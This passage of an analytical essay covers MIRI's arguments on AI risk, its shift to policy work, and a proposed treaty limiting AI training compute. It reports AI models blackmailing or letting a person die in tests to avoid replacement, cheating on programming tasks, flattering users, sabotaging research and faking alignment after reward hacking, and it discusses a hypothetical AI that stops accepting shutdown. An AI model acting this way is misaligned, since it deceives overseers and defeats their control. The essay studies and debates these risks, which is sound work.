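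Mechanize makes the more technical objection that evolution could change only the genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent changes every connection in the network directly, so it is more like learning in childhood than like evolution. Children raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral usually grow up to agree. S.K. answers that societies have been much less successful at teaching people not to have sex outside marriage.

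The comparisons to upbringing and evolution both have some force. Upbringing works fairly well, but children already have human instincts, and a neural network starts without them. A network does learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains it to be helpful, and evolution had no equivalent step. Evolution is therefore a good reason to worry that a network can end up with unintended goals, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that this will happen.

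Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, had raised a different challenge in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). MIRI's writers used to stress how hard it would be to tell a machine what people value. But GPT-4 could already judge most everyday outcomes about as sensibly as a person, and developers could use those judgements when training another AI. Barnett concluded that one part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected, and that MIRI should say so.

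Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a smart AI to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making that its goal. Soares had written the year before that a language model's good answers to moral questions were little evidence either way about alignment.

MIRI is right that an AI can understand what people value without caring about it. The happiness machine could have known that nobody wanted to live in a jar and still have been dangerous. But Barnett had not claimed otherwise. He argued that developers now have a usable, if imperfect, description of what people value, whereas in 2004 Yudkowsky could say only that the AI would do "something complicated" to get one. This is real progress on specifying what an AI should aim for, but it leaves open how to make the AI aim for it, which Soares regards as the harder question.

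### The sharp left turn

Soares's argument explains why an AI that has seemed aligned for years might suddenly stop being so:

1. Many different tasks teach an AI the same general skills, because the same methods of thinking work nearly everywhere.
2. Nothing similar pulls its goals towards the ones its makers intended.
3. At some point, its skills will start to work far outside anything it met in training.
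4. Some of the behaviour its makers trained into it, such as accepting shutdown, gets in the way of almost any goal.
5. So its abilities will carry over to the new situations, and its alignment will not.

The first two steps rest on a difference between beliefs and goals. An AI's false beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects, but an AI with the wrong goal may make no mistakes as long as that goal and the right one lead to the same actions. Yudkowsky compares step 4 to training a calculator to do arithmetic correctly except that 222 + 222 = 555. This might work on familiar sums, but the exception is less likely to survive as the machine understands addition better.

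Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AIs in video games. The AIs follow instructions in English, leave a game when certain characters tell them to, don't strip-mine the landscape and answer moral questions well. The staff decide that alignment was easy. Then one of the AIs becomes able to master physics and engineering by itself. It still avoids wishful thinking, because that is useful everywhere, but it loses its willingness to be shut down, because being shut down would stop it from achieving whatever goals it has.

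In his second post, Soares used this as a test for other people's plans, mostly through imaginary conversations that he admitted might misrepresent them. One plan was to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares asked how the truthfulness would survive the turn. Nobody knew how to make a powerful AI keep pursuing even a simple physical goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and truth is much harder to define than diamond. Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He thought it would stop understanding the first AI as soon as that AI invented concepts of its own. He thought more highly of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and of John Wentworth's search for concepts that any intelligent mind would share. He expected neither to succeed, but thought success in either could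 help with the real problem.

The strongest objection appears in Soares's own post, attributed to the researcher Vivek Hebbar. Every correction during training teaches an AI something about both how to succeed and what to aim for, so if the scoring is good, both should improve together. Soares replied that much of the improvement in ability will come from sources other than these corrections. Most of what modern humans can do comes from culture and books, and an AI might similarly gain abilities through its own thinking, with nobody correcting its goals along the way.

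So the argument depends heavily on where an AI's later abilities come from. Hebbar's objection is good as long as they come from training that people design and score, but it gets weaker as AIs learn more by themselves or train their successors. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* similarly traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. It sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do, but its conclusion is still mostly pessimistic.

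Mechanize calls the theory of the sharp left turn unfalsifiable before the turn happens, because it makes no clear predictions about weaker AIs. Soares had anticipated this objection. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might AIs passing certain thresholds of ability without a turn. He could not say what the thresholds were, only that he hoped to recognize them when he saw them. He also conceded that his theory predicts little further warning, and called this inconvenient. The theory is therefore hard to test, which is a reason to hold it less confidently than Soares and Yudkowsky do. It is not necessarily false, though, since some real dangers do give little warning.

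### Evidence from trained models

In 2022 there was little to test these arguments on. By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares had listed real cases in the book's online supplement, which Mechanize's essay quotes. In tests, some models had resorted to blackmail, or had let a person die in a made-up scenario, to avoid being replaced. One regularly cheated on programming tasks. Others had praised Hitler, flattered their users absurdly after an update, or encouraged people's delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should expect such behavior if training gives AIs "alien drives" that only mostly coincide with being helpful.

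Mechanize draws the opposite conclusion, because blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are things humans do, so the list fits "human drives" better than alien ones. The failures were also rare. Millions of people used these models every day in situations that training had not covered, and hardly ever caught one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence, because companies train the models until they sound friendly. Mechanize compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but which nobody believes without some specific sign.

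S.K. replies that some of the models' habits, such as a fixation on spirals and mystical language, are not very human. Even if AIs did have human drives, that would be little comfort, since ordinary humans have taken part in genocides.

The biscuit comparison leaves out that people come to trust a colleague by drawing on a great deal of knowledge about what other people are usually like. They have no such background knowledge about AIs. But if Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour as evidence for their theory, they have to treat good behaviour as at least weak evidence against it.

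Controlled experiments are more informative than lists of incidents. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, about one time in five on a selected set. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security.

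Researchers at Anthropic studied a more natural case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more willing to sabotage research and to pretend to be aligned. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but it mostly did not develop the other misconduct.

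Both experiments support the third argument. Training changed the models in ways their developers had not asked for, and in the Anthropic study good behaviour in one setting hid bad behaviour in another. But the experiments also support Christiano, because the faults appeared in models weak enough to study, and researchers could see them and learned something about how to prevent them. The changes were also fairly coherent, as if the models had drawn a conclusion about what sort of character they were supposed to be. That suggests goals that are easier to influence than the ones Yudkowsky describes, though it also means that a small mistake in training can affect a model's behaviour widely.

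The experiments provide much less evidence about the sharp left turn, because neither model had passed the kind of threshold Soares had in mind. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI, and calls such confidence premature. That confidence does seem far too high for arguments whose most important steps depend on analogies. But the replies would have to be much stronger to show that the risk is as low as the risks people accept from other technologies.

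### MIRI's old plan and everyone else's

Some of these arguments count especially against MIRI's own plan. Others, such as the need to get alignment right on the first critical try and the lack of a weak pivotal act, apply to anyone who builds a superintelligence. MIRI had accepted a form of both for years, and they were among its reasons for wanting a careful team to build it first.

The argument about inner goals applies to companies that use gradient descent. Under the old plan, designers would have understood the AI's goals because they had written them, so the argument counted in that plan's favour. This changed when MIRI failed to find a way to build an AI without gradient descent.

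*AGI Ruin* criticizes MIRI's own designs most strongly. Yudkowsky rejects two approaches to alignment that were once the institute's plans. The 2004 plan was to build a Sovereign, an AI that wants what humanity would want on reflection. He argues that this can't be done on the first attempt because the goal is too complicated to teach without practice. He considers the 2017 plan, a limited AI that accepts correction, less hopeless. But almost any goal would give such an AI reasons to stay in control, and accepting correction goes against those reasons.

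Yudkowsky had also given up on mathematical proof as a way to make AI safe. In the 2021 chat, Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher and one of the first to write about AIs' drive to protect themselves, proposed computers that would run an AI's software only after checking a proof that it was safe. Checking a proof takes little computation, and an AI had already proved 56% of the theorems in a large mathematical library. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be. One can prove limits on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but, he said, "It wasn't floating-point error that was going to kill you". Omohundro gave the example of a robot butler that provably never leaves the house. That guarantee is meaningful for a limited machine if its designers can precisely define the house and the robot's position, but nobody has a comparable definition of not harming people.

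Soares now called the search for provable guarantees "silly", whereas in 2008 Yudkowsky had seen no route to a Friendly AI without proofs.

The most damaging argument against the old plan was that it would take too long. Soares still thought a few researchers MIRI supported, including Garrabrant and Kosoy, were working on the right problems. But at the pace of the previous decade, he expected research like theirs to take about a century to explain minds well enough to align them. He thought the odds might improve if fifty people were doing it instead of three to six.

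## Why did MIRI turn from research to governments?

In 2021, Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that humanity might simply agree not to build AGI. By January 2024, such an agreement was MIRI's main goal. Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the change in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI would press the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain the danger to a wide audience, and continue some research, though policy and communications would probably take priority.

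### Two changes of mind

An international halt would be hard to agree on and enforce, so until recently MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution, even though nobody had made much progress towards one. Bourgon explains that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find one in time, and more hopeful about public communication.

Bourgon writes that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to do so. The change of strategy could therefore be right even if a halt is unlikely. A halt would also give alignment researchers more time, which matters because a breakthrough is of little use if it comes too late.

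MIRI had lost most of its hope in research before 2023. It says it first cut its alignment work in late 2020 and 2021, after the secret programme had failed. The strength of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was new evidence, and it made some at MIRI think AGI might need few or no further ideas.

The new models were evidence about how soon AGI might arrive, not about how hard it is to align. A shorter wait for AGI leaves less time for diplomacy as well as for research, so the models were a reason to turn to governments only if governments had become easier to persuade.

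Bourgon thought they had. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March *TIME* published his article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, says it led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. People at MIRI were surprised by how reasonably many non-specialists reacted when they first heard about the risk.

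Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, also warned about the danger in public. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then joined hundreds of researchers and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement, which called for the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

On 6 December 2023, Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum on AI risk. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking them for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI could lead to a doomsday scenario. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) recalls telling the forum that general AI systems would differ from earlier technologies and that the methods of the last fifty years would not be enough. At the beginning of the year, nobody at MIRI would have predicted that senators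 would take notes on the subject.

All this is better evidence that people were paying attention than that they agreed. People click on shocking articles whether or not they believe them. The extinction statement did not commit its signers to anything specific, and the three companies went on building more powerful models. The senators also heard from people who disagreed with Bourgon. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) referred to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". In Data & Society's *Written Statement US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Janet Haven argued that the best way to deal with AI's theoretical future risks was to deal with the harm it was already doing.

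Still, MIRI claimed only that its hopes had risen from a very low level, and the evidence is enough to support that. Bourgon also had a fallback if governments were not ready to stop large training runs. MIRI could help prepare policies for them to use later, for example after an AI disaster that did not kill everyone.

### The staff poll

In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

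The outlier has a large effect on the mean. MIRI did not publish the number of replies, but suppose there were ten. The answers would then add up to 146 years, and without the outlier the average would be

(146 − 52) / 9 ≈ 10.4 years.

The median therefore gives a better idea of what a typical researcher at MIRI believed.

Nine years from the poll is 2032. In 2017, MIRI's researchers had thought there was a medium-to-high chance that nobody would have built AGI by 2035, so they had probably come to expect AGI sooner. But the staff had changed since 2017, and the two forecasts may have used different definitions of AGI.

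The poll helps explain why MIRI's leaders thought research would be too slow, but it can't have caused the change of strategy, which was well under way by the autumn. It is also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because it records the guesses of a few people who had chosen to work on the subject. In 2022 Soares had guessed that research like MIRI's would take about a century at its existing pace. If that is right, even 52 years is not enough, so the case against relying on research depends more on his guess than on the poll.

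MIRI has since described its expectations more broadly, writing on its website that it is uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

### What MIRI had said about outreach

Five years earlier, MIRI had rejected this kind of work. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares explained that when he and his colleagues said they were doing alignment research, "we really genuinely don't mean outreach". They were not trying to make machine-learning researchers take safety more seriously, or to influence anyone else. He gave three reasons:

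- Outreach already made up most of the work that people did out of concern about AGI. Some researchers even chose technical problems partly to draw others into the field.
- MIRI was better at research than at outreach.
- Deconfusion has usually come from small groups, and often has to happen one step at a time.

The last reason assumed that MIRI's research would succeed in time, and by 2024 its leaders no longer believed that. Their view of what other groups were neglecting had also changed. In MIRI's communications strategy (MIRI, 2024), its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote that many organisations were already building coalitions and looking for compromises. Duleba also wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public, and that MIRI could be the group that said plainly that AI might kill everyone.

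People had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and stick to ideas that politicians take seriously. She answered that MIRI was asking for too much for this to work. Politicians usually compromise, and she feared that they would weaken a law against dangerous AI until it no longer protected anyone. She thought they would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that everyone, including their own children, would die without it. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI to meetings, and that MIRI was new to this work and probably making some mistakes.

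MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the voters whom elected politicians want to please. It would keep talking to technical experts, partly because they could hold its arguments to a high standard. It would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, since others were better at both. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because he already had more demands on his time and energy than he could meet.

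Duleba makes a good case that somebody should speak bluntly. It is less clear that MIRI was the right organisation to do it, since it had spent most of the previous decade talking to mathematicians and AI researchers.

### Smarter people first

MIRI does not want a halt to last forever, because its leaders think it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should first make some people considerably more intelligent and then leave alignment to them, rather than spend the halt working on it at our current level of intelligence.

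One way to do this would be uploading, which means running scanned brains as software. Other proposals are biological, such as editing genes or selecting embryos.

Bourgon gives Soares's practical argument for this order. If governments had stopped AI development and a company then said it knew how to continue safely, regulators would struggle to tell whether this was true. Human enhancement carries far lower risks, and what counts as success is much clearer. It could also bring some of the benefits people hope to get from aligned AI, including protection against other threats to humanity's survival.

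This reverses an important step in the 2017 plan, in which an AI might have helped to upload people or make them smarter as its pivotal act. Under the new plan, people would do this without an AGI while governments kept the danger away. MIRI had always believed that alignment needed a few brilliant people but had never found enough of them, and this is also a drastic answer to that problem.

Readers of MIRI's update disagreed about how long enhancement would take. One thought gene editing could not work within the next few decades, because thousands of genes each have a tiny effect on intelligence. This reader thought selecting embryos would work, but would take decades or generations. Another replied that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. But the child would still have to grow up and learn mathematics before working on alignment.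 If the poll was roughly right about AGI, enhancement depends on a long halt.

Uploading might be faster, but it has its own dangers. One reader pointed out that whoever owned the computer would have absolute power over the person running on it. Others worried about uploads that could think much faster than ordinary people, copy themselves and alter their own minds. Such an upload might be a superintelligence, and nobody could be sure it would stay as humane as the person it came from. These are strong objections, but they don't apply to someone who is merely born cleverer.

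Several readers asked why MIRI didn't fund enhancement research. Someone at MIRI replied that it probably made more sense to encourage other people to do the work.

### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart managed MIRI's research and disagreed with its choice of priorities. MIRI published the disagreement in a footnote to the strategy update.

Thiergart accepted that a push on policy and communications could help in the short term. But she thought MIRI's longer-term comparative advantage was research, as Soares had also said in 2018. She wanted MIRI to hire more people for experimental work and to aim its research at questions regulators needed to answer, such as how to base safety standards on things they could measure.

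She also wanted MIRI to present technical arguments, preferably with experimental evidence, to government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, instead of philosophical arguments to the public. She expected this to achieve more than any attempt to win substantial regulation within one to three years.

Her plan would produce something useful even if governments never agreed to a halt. But standards and better-informed companies are not enough if MIRI's leaders are right that everyone will die if any company builds a superintelligence soon. The dispute is partly about MIRI's skills and partly about how much a smaller step would achieve.

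### Do a few failures show that alignment is too hard?

One reader of the update thought people might solve alignment within ten years, without any enhancement. The reader estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever come up with an original approach to the problem, and that many of them had similar assumptions. It would not be surprising, then, if they had all failed for the same reason.

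The reader compared them to the physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought light must travel through. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the main ideas of special relativity, but they could not give up the notion of absolute rest. Albert Einstein gave it up, and the problem soon looked very different. On this view, the field needs more people who start from different assumptions, and MIRI's pessimism might discourage them.

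A simple calculation supports part of this objection. Suppose that each of twenty people has an independent 5% chance of solving the problem. The chance that they all fail is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Twenty people could therefore well all fail even if each had a 5% chance of success. With the same chance each, another twenty would have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. And if the first twenty all thought alike, we can infer even less from their failures about what someone with a different approach could do.

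So the field's record can't justify MIRI's pessimism by itself. MIRI also needs its arguments about why the problem is hard, and those are open to dispute. But the objection is a weak argument against a halt, because if a breakthrough might come from an unexpected direction at an unpredictable time, researchers would benefit from having longer to look for it.

Another reader complained that by giving up, MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Someone replied that MIRI should do what it thinks will work, and not pretend to be hopeful to keep others trying. That seems right, as long as MIRI doesn't present its forecast as more certain than it is.

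### What if alignment seems to be going well?

Wei Dai had a different worry. If MIRI told everyone that alignment is extremely hard, and a few years later companies seemed to be making good progress on it, MIRI and those close to it could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings about AI. This could happen even if the progress only looked real to people who couldn't tell the difference. Other groups that had called for a pause might suffer too.

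Dai supported a pause without sharing MIRI's confidence. He gave about a 50% chance that failed alignment would cost humanity most of its future, and about a 50% chance that humanity would lose it in some other way even if alignment succeeded. Together these make

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

He thought this was more than enough to justify stopping, and that campaigners should also mention the other dangers. For example, people who controlled a superintelligence might not be wise enough to use it well, and AIs might become very good at persuading people of falsehoods.

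MIRI's side replied that an organisation should say what it believes. If MIRI turns out to be wrong about alignment, people should trust it less on other subjects and listen to whoever was right. Besides the claim that alignment is generations away, MIRI relied on points that policymakers can easily check: nobody has solved the problem, experts disagree about how to solve it, and many leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure.

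MIRI was more reluctant to talk about people misusing a superintelligence. A government that thinks its enemies could control one will probably conclude that it could too, and will try to build one first. MIRI's staff member thought it very unlikely that anyone would control the first superintelligences, so warning about misuse would be misleading as well as dangerous.

The reply deals well with the question of honesty but only partly answers Dai's practical concern, because MIRI's mistakes could still damage other groups that never made the same claim. The person replying also admitted that the claim matters to the case for a halt, saying they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time.

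### New leaders and new teams

MIRI announced its new leadership in October 2023, three months before it published its full reasoning for the change in strategy. MIRI said technical research was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future". Bourgon had taken over from Soares on a trial basis in February and officially in June. Soares became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board in recognition of the influence he already had.

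The change of chief executive was partly a formality, since Bourgon had done much of the day-to-day management for years. But Soares wrote that morale had been low and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths. He thought Bourgon was better placed to use the new political openings. The three men still disagreed about which technical research was worth doing, so the board gave each a separate budget for it, according to MIRI.

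MIRI continued to describe itself publicly as a technical research organization for a while after its focus shifted. In his *Written statement* (2023) for the Senate forum, dated 29 November, Bourgon told senators that "we study the technical challenges" of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

At the start of 2024 the communications team consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of MIRI's communications work alone since 2014. Three more people had joined by the end of April. Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes a difficult first year. Everyone agreed on the danger and the need for a halt, but not on how to explain them. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching hard ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring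 Duleba thought the disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything.

The new website missed its 2024 launch date, and some of the team were disappointed at how little they had written. Duleba stopped managing the team at the end of the year to work with Yudkowsky. In 2023 journalists had wanted more interviews than MIRI could give, but demand had eased by the time the new staff were in place. Public interest was one of MIRI's main reasons for changing strategy, and because of these early delays it missed part of the period when that interest was strongest.

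The communications team had more success in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but that it is not yet clear whether they will act on it. By then the team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

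MIRI also created a technical governance team, which began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett and hoped to have five to eight members by the end of 2024. The team would look for weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies, answer governments' requests for comments, and work out the technical details of possible regulation. This work was close to what Thiergart had asked for in her dissent, although it did not change MIRI's overall priorities.

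### The end of agent foundations at MIRI

In January 2024, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding its research team. By the end of June the agent foundations team had left.

MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. Its leaders had considered giving the researchers a different focus, or letting them work as an independent group whose finances MIRI would manage, but decided to part ways. They praised the team's "stellar work" and wished its members well as independent researchers.

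In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to this decision, and then on applying for grants and jobs. After more than a month without a job, he asked readers for monthly donations. He planned to keep studying when an agent can trust its successors.

One reader of the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would drop the research that a pause was supposed to make time for. The reader argued that even if smarter people would finish the job, they would surely benefit from as much earlier work as possible. MIRI answered that it still supported some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders had too little hope in that approach to keep funding it.

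This answer is consistent, since MIRI could think the work was worth doing and still prefer to spend its money on seeking a halt. But that left other funders to support the field. Another reader, who was helping the researchers find a new home, at first thought the decision was a serious mistake. After talking to the researchers, this reader concluded that they would be better off raising their own money and choosing their own goals than staying in an organisation that had lost hope in their work.

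Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, said in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that he personally considered the team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency.

### Would donors pay for it?

MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund a political campaign. It had not run a fundraiser since 2019. At the end of 2024 it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it put off asking for more.

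In December 2025 MIRI set out to raise $6 million. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money, so many of MIRI's old supporters had accepted the change. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

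Almost four-fifths of the $16.3 million came from those last two donors, so the total is weak evidence of how widely people support the new strategy. But MIRI can afford to pursue the strategy for several years, which is about as much time as many of its researchers thought it had.

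## How is MIRI's proposed halt meant to work, and how far has it got?

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gave its objective as "Shut it Down", meaning a halt to all development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide. As a less dramatic request, it asked governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch". Governments would agree in advance on controls over computing power and on quick procedures for using them, so that they could halt dangerous AI work whenever they decided to. This differs from the shutdown button in MIRI's older research, which was part of the machine itself.

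By the time *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, members of both houses of the US Congress had asked which laws would help. MIRI's technical governance team sketched an answer for the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which opens by admitting "We are not policy experts". A footnote on the site acknowledges that countries may prefer smaller steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open. MIRI doesn't recommend waiting, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand, but its governance team also works on these smaller proposals.

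That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a fuller version, a draft agreement with commentary. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already presented a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium, modelled partly on the treaties covering nuclear and chemical weapons, so MIRI's description of the November report as "first-of-its-kind" in its December newsletter (2025) is too generous.

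### What the agreement would limit

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The agreement would set two limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train an AI without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train an AI at all.

Companies had passed the upper limit well before MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the proposal, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

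A limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, then after three years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today. The agreement would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. The second kind would probably include research on training large models across scattered ordinary computers.

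### How governments would check

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful countries could join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join a coalition that includes both countries.

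The coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Its intelligence and police agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Tracking new chips should be easier, because few companies can make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

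Inspectors in these facilities would check whether the chips were running an existing AI or training a new one. They would need physical access at first. The coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which would allow fewer inspections and more freedom to use the chips for harmless work.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the plan, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it would be hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. Scher took as a model the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals and checked on each other. AI chips are harder to monitor than missiles, which have only one purpose, because the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

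Research would be harder to police than chips. The coalition would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, but one person could think of a new algorithm and test it in experiments small enough to need no approval. This looks like the weakest part of the agreement, and over a halt lasting decades, policing research might matter more than policing chips.

### Violators, and the end of the halt

Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused or cheated would face export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans. If that failed, the coalition would "disrupt" their work on superintelligence.

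That word allows for the use of force. Abecassis, one of the report's authors, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. Yudkowsky was more explicit in his 2023 *TIME* article, arguing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Such threats might work against a small country, but if the United States or China cheated, the other would have to tolerate it, leave the agreement or risk a war between nuclear powers. The draft therefore supports each of them independently checking the other's compliance, so that neither has to rely on the other's word.

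The halt is supposed to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think may take decades. The limits could change while the agreement was in force, so governments might relax them step by step, but somebody would have to judge when this was safe. Scher and colleagues quote a public statement from late 2025 under which a ban would end only after "broad scientific consensus" and strong public support. A consensus might never come, or governments tired of waiting might declare one too early.

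### Why not a single international project?

Many people who accept the danger would prefer one careful international project to no project. Under this plan, countries would ban AI development everywhere else and let the world's best researchers work together without a race. MIRI's 2017 strategy had allowed for such a project.

In a post of 15 September 2025, MIRI considered the best version of this plan, with tight international controls and no competitors, and concluded, "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die." MIRI had already given up on building AGI itself, and was now telling everyone else not to build it either, however good their institutions.

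*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, gives the fullest explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that cooperation removes the pressure to hurry but doesn't supply the missing knowledge, just as an international team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than a single alchemist can.

They also distrust the people who would run such a project. Its director would have to refuse thousands of research proposals over several decades, while enthusiastic scientists promised a cure for cancer if they could build something slightly more powerful. The director might come to see approving research as the job. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that people can tolerate only about three delays. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after three delays, and it broke apart, killing the crew. Three months later, the operators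 at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test after three earlier attempts had failed.

They admit they are less sure about institutions than about AI, and the rule of three doesn't hold for every launch. In 1995 NASA called off a flight of the shuttle *Columbia* six times before launching it. The argument can still work if projects fail only some of the time, because when one wrong decision can kill everyone, a director who resists pressure 99 times out of 100 isn't good enough.

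The argument from alchemy depends on how much the project's researchers could learn from studying weaker AIs. Christiano thinks they could learn a lot, in which case a project without competitors could do this research much more safely than a company in a race. MIRI thinks they would learn too little before somebody approved a fatal step. The worry about directors also applies to MIRI's own plan, because the officials who decide when to end the halt would hear the same promises.

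MIRI also objects to a US national project, which its *Summary* (2026) of its research on governance and extinction describes as a government effort, perhaps like the Manhattan Project, to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. MIRI prefers the off-switch and halt because they would stop companies from building a superintelligence they can't steer. It also says that the same monitoring would help against terrorists and other misusers, and that building the monitoring cooperatively would make war less likely.

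### Could a ban be enforced?

In 2001, Yudkowsky objected that cheaper computers would eventually defeat any ban. Scher and colleagues answer that, for now, frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They concede that improvements in AI could make their agreement less effective, and that with every year of delay more people will have more hardware.

A rough calculation shows how much protection the chip rules would give. Suppose that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, about half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic. Sixteen of them would reach the upper limit after

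10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) = 62.5 million seconds,

or about two years. The small clusters that escape monitoring are therefore not very dangerous one at a time. But a secret cluster of 1,000 chips would get there in less than twelve days. At the 2025 price, those chips would cost about $31 million, which many governments and companies could afford.

One such run would use less computation than DeepSeek-R1 did, and a superintelligence would presumably need far more. So the low limit gives inspectors time to find a hidden cluster before it does irreversible harm. How much time they have depends on how well the ban on research works.

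Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten had much the same dispute. The objection was that countries would hide their clusters and improve their algorithms cheaply. One reader replied that this reasoning would rule out all arms control, although many arms control treaties exist. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a treaty is worthless unless it is perfect. But the comparison is less reassuring if MIRI is right about superintelligence, because the chemical weapons treaty has survived violations, whereas the first country to cheat its way to superintelligence would kill everyone.

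### What would waiting cost?

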